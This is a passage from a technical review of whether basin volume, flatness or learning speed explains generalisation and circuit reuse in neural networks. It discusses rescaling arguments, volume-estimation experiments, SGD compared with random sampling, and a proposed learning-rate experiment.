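*Sharp Minima Can Generalize For Deep Nets* (Dinh, Pascanu and colleagues, 2017) shows that rescaling the weights of a ReLU network can make its minima arbitrarily sharp without changing its function. The rescaling multiplies one layer's weights by a factor α and divides the next layer's by α. With α = 10, curvatures in the first layer fall by a factor of 100 and those in the second rise by a factor of 100. The volume of a small low-loss region changes by a factor of α raised to the difference between the numbers of weights in the two layers. For a network with 784 inputs, 100 hidden neurons and 10 outputs, that factor is 10^77,400 when α = 10. Raw sharpness and raw local volume therefore can't be used to rank two functions unless the scale of the weights is fixed.

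Adding up the volume of all the rescaled copies doesn't help, because Dinh and colleagues prove that the total is infinite for every minimum with non-zero weights in both layers. For example, in the network that multiplies by a and then by b, the low-loss band around ab = 1 at a tolerance of 0.0001 has an area of 0.046 between a = 1 and a = 10, another 0.046 between 10 and 100, and so on. If a and b are instead initialised from standard Gaussians, the whole band has a probability of about 0.0027, since very large weights almost never occur. Weighting volume by the initialisation distribution therefore makes it finite, and also makes it depend on where training starts.

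Rescaling doesn't affect the local learning coefficient λ, but λ also leaves out any difference in scale between two solutions that really are different.

Researchers disagree about how much this omission matters. Some argue that with enough data, a basin with more free directions outweighs any other, however large the other's constant factor. Others argue that the constant still matters because the term with λ is larger only by a factor of the logarithm of the amount of data. The curvatures of real networks also fall off gradually, so the number of free directions is not clearly defined.

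A calculation supports the second view when differences in λ are small and the first when they are large. Suppose one basin fixes 299 parameters and another fixes 300. With a million examples, the extra fixed parameter reduces the second basin's volume by a factor of 1,000, or 6.9 nats. The second basin makes up for this if it is only 2.3% wider in each of its 300 curved directions. For 200 separate parameters to match 10 shared ones, each separate direction would have to be about 700 times as wide as a shared one, but in the calculation for 20 tasks it was 4.5 times as wide.

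### Tests in very small networks

Hebbar found that neither dimension nor circuit complexity predicted the outcome well in experiments using networks with about 20 parameters and 4 data points. In further experiments on tiny datasets, adding parameters made training less likely to end at a solution whose Hessian had less than the maximum possible rank. He guessed that larger networks have more of the less flat basins. Generalisation still became more consistent between runs, and the networks converged on a function that looked natural to him but that no simple circuit could model.

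*Broad Basins and Data Compression* (2022), the product of an eight-day research sprint, describes a similar test. The researchers trained networks of several widths to compute XOR, which is true when exactly one of two inputs is on and has only four possible examples. They trained each width from 150 random starting points and counted the near-zero eigenvalues of the Hessian at the end of every run to estimate the dimension of the solution set. The most common dimension was slightly below the highest that still fits the data, although the researchers had expected most runs to reach that maximum. Wider networks reached it in fewer runs.

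A solution set of higher dimension may not attract more starting points, although their expectation assumed that it would. A valley whose floor is a line attracts starting points from both sides, so a one-dimensional solution set can draw from a two-dimensional area. A flat plateau with steep walls may draw from a smaller area. A commenter on the post argued that a wide, sloping hole is easier to fall into than a narrow, cylindrical one, even if the sloping hole's bottom is a single point, and suggested comparing all the curvatures of the common solutions with those of the flattest ones.

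Another explanation in the post is that solutions of slightly lower dimension have more symmetric copies, so there are more of them to find.

### Counting the places for a circuit

Separate circuits can be arranged in more ways than a shared one, as the earlier count of 20! arrangements showed, and a learner that favors solutions by volume is affected by the combined volume of all the arrangements. In his replies to comments, Hebbar called the number of solution sets the most important factor he had neglected and linked it to permutations of neurons.

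The following estimate of the effect's size is original to this report. In a layer of 1,000 neurons, each extra distinct neuron can go in about 1,000 places, which adds ln 1,000, or 6.9 nats. Suppose that the neuron has 20 parameters to fix and that 5% of the inputs use it. At nh = 1,000, each parameter subtracts 1.97 nats, so the neuron subtracts about 39 nats in total. The extra placements offset less than a fifth of that, so the shared solution keeps most of its advantage. Doubling the layer's width adds only another 0.7 nats per neuron.

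For rarely used neurons, the two effects can cancel. With h = 1 and 1,000 examples, a neuron that memorises a single example is used on one input in a thousand. Its 20 parameters then subtract 6.9 nats, the same amount that placement adds. Neurons with very few parameters also subtract little. At 5% use, three parameters subtract 5.9 nats, less than the placements add.

The XOR networks had little data and small hidden neurons, each with two incoming weights, a bias and an outgoing weight. With h = 1, using a neuron on one of the four examples subtracts 1.4 nats, while the choice of where to place it in a layer of ten adds 2.3 nats. Solutions with more distinct neurons could therefore be more common in total even though each one is less flat. This calculation exaggerates the effect because basins this broad overlap, and the experiment didn't count solutions. Still, the fact that dimension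 didn't predict outcomes in such tiny networks is weak evidence about larger ones with more data.

### The volumes of trained networks

Scherlis and Belrose estimated volumes in networks with up to 31 million parameters. They moved a trained network's parameters in a random direction until its outputs had changed by a fixed amount, usually an average KL divergence (a measure of the difference between two probability distributions) of 0.01 nats. They repeated this for many directions and used the distances to estimate the size of the surrounding region, weighted by the initialisation distribution. For Pythia 31M, a small language model, they estimated a one in 10^360,000,000 chance that a random initialisation would land in that region.

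That is more than 11 decimal digits for each parameter, although language models usually tolerate much coarser rounding of their weights. Some of the improbability may come from weights that training has moved far outside their usual starting range. The method also tends to underestimate a region's volume when the region is long in a few directions and thin in most others, because a random direction nearly always reaches the edge after a short distance. Scherlis and Belrose reduced this error by choosing flatter directions more often, but they don't know how far their estimates remain from the true values.

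The main comparison used two versions of ConvNeXt, an image network with 3.4 million parameters. Both fitted the training images, but the loss for one version, the poisoned network, also rewarded poor performance on a separate set of images. The poisoned network generalised worse and ended with the smaller volume, although its volume was the larger of the two for much of training. It fell below the ordinary network's volume only after about 30,000 steps, as the poisoned network overfitted.

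As the tolerance fell, the estimated volumes shrank with an exponent close to N/2, where N is the number of parameters. A bowl with no flat directions has this exponent. If both ConvNeXt networks have it too, the difference between them is only in the constant that λ leaves out. Scherlis and Belrose suspect that the exponent is so high because they required unchanged outputs instead of low loss, or because the Gaussian distribution cuts off flat directions. Using random straight lines may also contribute, since almost every such line has some component along a curved direction.

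The method could also miss the effect of reuse. Scherlis and Belrose show that in a high-dimensional ellipsoid, the distance to the edge in a typical direction depends only on the average curvature. In the calculation for T tasks, shared and separate circuits have the same total curvature, so this distance would be the same for both. Detecting the shared solution's larger volume would require sampling rare directions or using a good method for finding flat ones.

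In *Sharp Minima Can Generalize*, Fan, Sandlund and Ko (2025) also measured basins along random directions, but they compared networks trained on different amounts of data. A network trained on all 60,000 MNIST images of handwritten digits also has a low loss on any 60 of them. In the loss landscape of those 60 images, its basin was smaller than those of networks trained on the 60 alone, although it generalised far better. At every dataset size they tried on MNIST and CIFAR-10, training found larger basins than those of networks trained on more data.

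The pattern did not always hold in arithmetic modulo 97 or in a task of separating points on spirals, where training on larger datasets sometimes ended in a smaller basin than a comparison network's. Fan and colleagues suggest that many small basins can have more total volume than a few large ones, the same offsetting effect as the number of placements. They also note that volumes varied as much between random seeds as between the networks they wanted to compare.

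In one experiment, extending training on modular arithmetic from 500 to 5,000 epochs sharply raised accuracy on unseen examples, while the estimated volume of the basin fell steadily. This seems to conflict with the falling learning coefficient that Cullen and colleagues measured during grokking, which suggests a broader basin. Both findings can be right if the loss around the final network curves in fewer directions but more steeply, because the loss along random directions depends mainly on total curvature.

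### Training compared with random sampling

*Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?* (2020) measures how often training reaches each solution, which these volume estimates do not. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) is gradient descent on small random batches of examples. The researchers trained between 10,000 and a million networks from random starting points, stopped each when it first got every training example right, and recorded its answers on a set of test inputs. The frequency of each pattern of answers gives the probability of each function under training. Scherlis and Belrose cite the results as evidence that SGD may be an approximate Bayesian sampler whose prior is the distribution of functions in randomly initialised networks.

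Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko made a more direct comparison in *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis* (2026), using networks whose weights could only be +1 or −1. These weights can't be rescaled, and volume is just the number of networks, so the choice of measure isn't a problem. They used a sampling method from physics to estimate how many of the networks that classified every training image correctly had each level of test accuracy. These numbers fall so steeply on either side of their peak that a network chosen at random from this group would almost certainly have a test accuracy close to the peak. The table compares the test accuracy at the peak with the average from gradient descent for a network of about 76,000 weights.

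| Images | Training examples | Random perfect fit | Gradient descent | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 30 | 28.5% | 58.7% | 30.2 |
| Handwritten digits | 300 | 66.6% | 83.2% | 16.6 |
| Handwritten digits | 600 | 75.0% | 88.5% | 13.5 |
| Clothing | 30 | 31.7% | 58.8% | 27.1 |
| Clothing | 300 | 62.1% | 76.5% | 14.4 |
| Clothing | 600 | 67.3% | 76.4% | 9.1 |

Gradient descent found networks that are very rare among the perfect fits, so the density term must have been large. The gap generally shrank as data increased, although for a deeper network on digits it grew from 8.3 to 12.6 points between 300 and 600 examples. Pakman and colleagues compared networks with equal training accuracy, not equal loss, so some of gradient descent's advantage could come from a lower loss on the same correct answers.

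Pakman and colleagues suggest that dataset size explains why two earlier results conflict. Peleg and Hein (2024) guessed weights at random until a network fitted up to 32 examples, and the resulting networks generalised worse than those trained with SGD. Yang and colleagues (2026) used much more data and found that the most common low-loss networks often generalised at least as well as carefully optimised ones. If Pakman and colleagues are right, volume is a poor predictor of which solutions training finds when data are scarce, but a better one as the amount of data grows. However, their experiments stop at 600 examples, where a substantial gap remains.

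### A race between circuits

In *The Neural Race Reduction*, Saxe, Sodhani and Lewallen (2022) attribute a preference for shared circuits to the speed of learning, not to volume. They studied gated linear networks, whose linear pathways are switched on or off for each input. In one example, each pairing of ten input groups with ten output groups is a task, and all 100 tasks use the same mapping. The network can give every task its own hidden pathway or send several tasks through the same one.

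Every task that uses a weight contributes to that weight's gradient. If P tasks share a hidden pathway, its hidden weights learn at a rate proportional to P, and the weights leading into and out of it learn at a rate proportional to √P. When all 100 tasks share one pathway, the hidden weights learn 100 times as fast as in a network with one pathway per task, and the connecting weights ten times as fast, starting from the same values. The shared pathway reduces the error first, leaving little error for the slower pathways to learn from.

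In a simplified model, training favors a shared circuit much more strongly when the weights start small. The model has 20 equally common tasks that all need the output 1. Each task adds the output of the shared circuit to that of its own separate circuit, and each circuit's output is the product of two equal weights. The shared weights receive gradient from all the tasks, so their logarithms grow 20 times as fast as those of the separate weights. If every weight starts at 0.01, each separate circuit supplies only 0.016% of its task's output at the end of training. If every weight starts at 0.6, it supplies 37%, because the network begins close to a solution and training ends before the shared weights grow much larger than the separate ones. These results follow from the gradients and starting values, without considering basin volumes.

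Saxe and colleagues found the same dependence on initialisation. Networks with small and large starting weights all fitted the training data, but only those with small starting weights developed shared representations and solved combinations of input and output groups absent from training. Sharing also needed enough tasks, and the shared pathway reliably dominated once training covered about 40% of the combinations. Experiments with transformed versions of MNIST and CIFAR-10 had a similar threshold. The researchers set the switches by hand, so the results show which of the available pathways comes to dominate, but not whether an ordinary network would create a shared pathway.

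The race may also be weaker in language models, which usually train with Adam or a variant of it. Adam divides each parameter's gradient by a running average of its size. If every step used all the data, this would largely cancel a 20-fold difference in gradient size between shared and separate weights. But Scherlis and Belrose argue that adaptive methods such as Adam should also weaken the influence of volume, so comparing Adam with SGD wouldn't show which explanation is right.

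### Separating speed from volume

Both explanations predict more sharing when many tasks need the same computation, so a test that separates them has to change the speed of learning without changing the basin volumes. Changing the size of the starting weights affects both. Smaller weights give the faster circuit more time to become dominant, but they also narrow the initialisation distribution, which favours solutions with a small total weight, including shared ones.

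Changing the learning rates would be a better test of whether speed or volume explains reuse. An experiment could train a network in which 20 tasks can use either a shared pathway or pathways of their own, with the shared pathway's learning rate divided by 20. This would not change the loss at any point or the initialisation distribution, so every volume would stay the same. In the simplified model, shared and separate circuits would grow at the same rate and each supply half of the output. Shared solutions should become much rarer if speed is the reason for reuse, but their frequency should hardly change if volume is. Using all the data at every step would keep random variation between batches from affecting the result.

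The experiment would have to use little enough data that training sometimes reaches each kind of solution. In the earlier example with 20 tasks and a ten-parameter circuit, the shared solution's log volume is larger by 1.4 nats at nh = 1. If we ignore placements, a process that finds solutions in proportion to their volume should find the shared one in about 80% of runs. At nh = 10 the difference is 28.5 nats, and a million runs would probably never produce the separate solution. In a small enough network, researchers could measure both volumes by drawing random initialisations and keeping those that already fit the data to the chosen tolerance. They could then train thousands of networks to the same loss and classify each by whether disabling the shared pathway harms all the tasks. Finally, they could compare how often each solution appears with its volume, at both settings of the learning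 rate.
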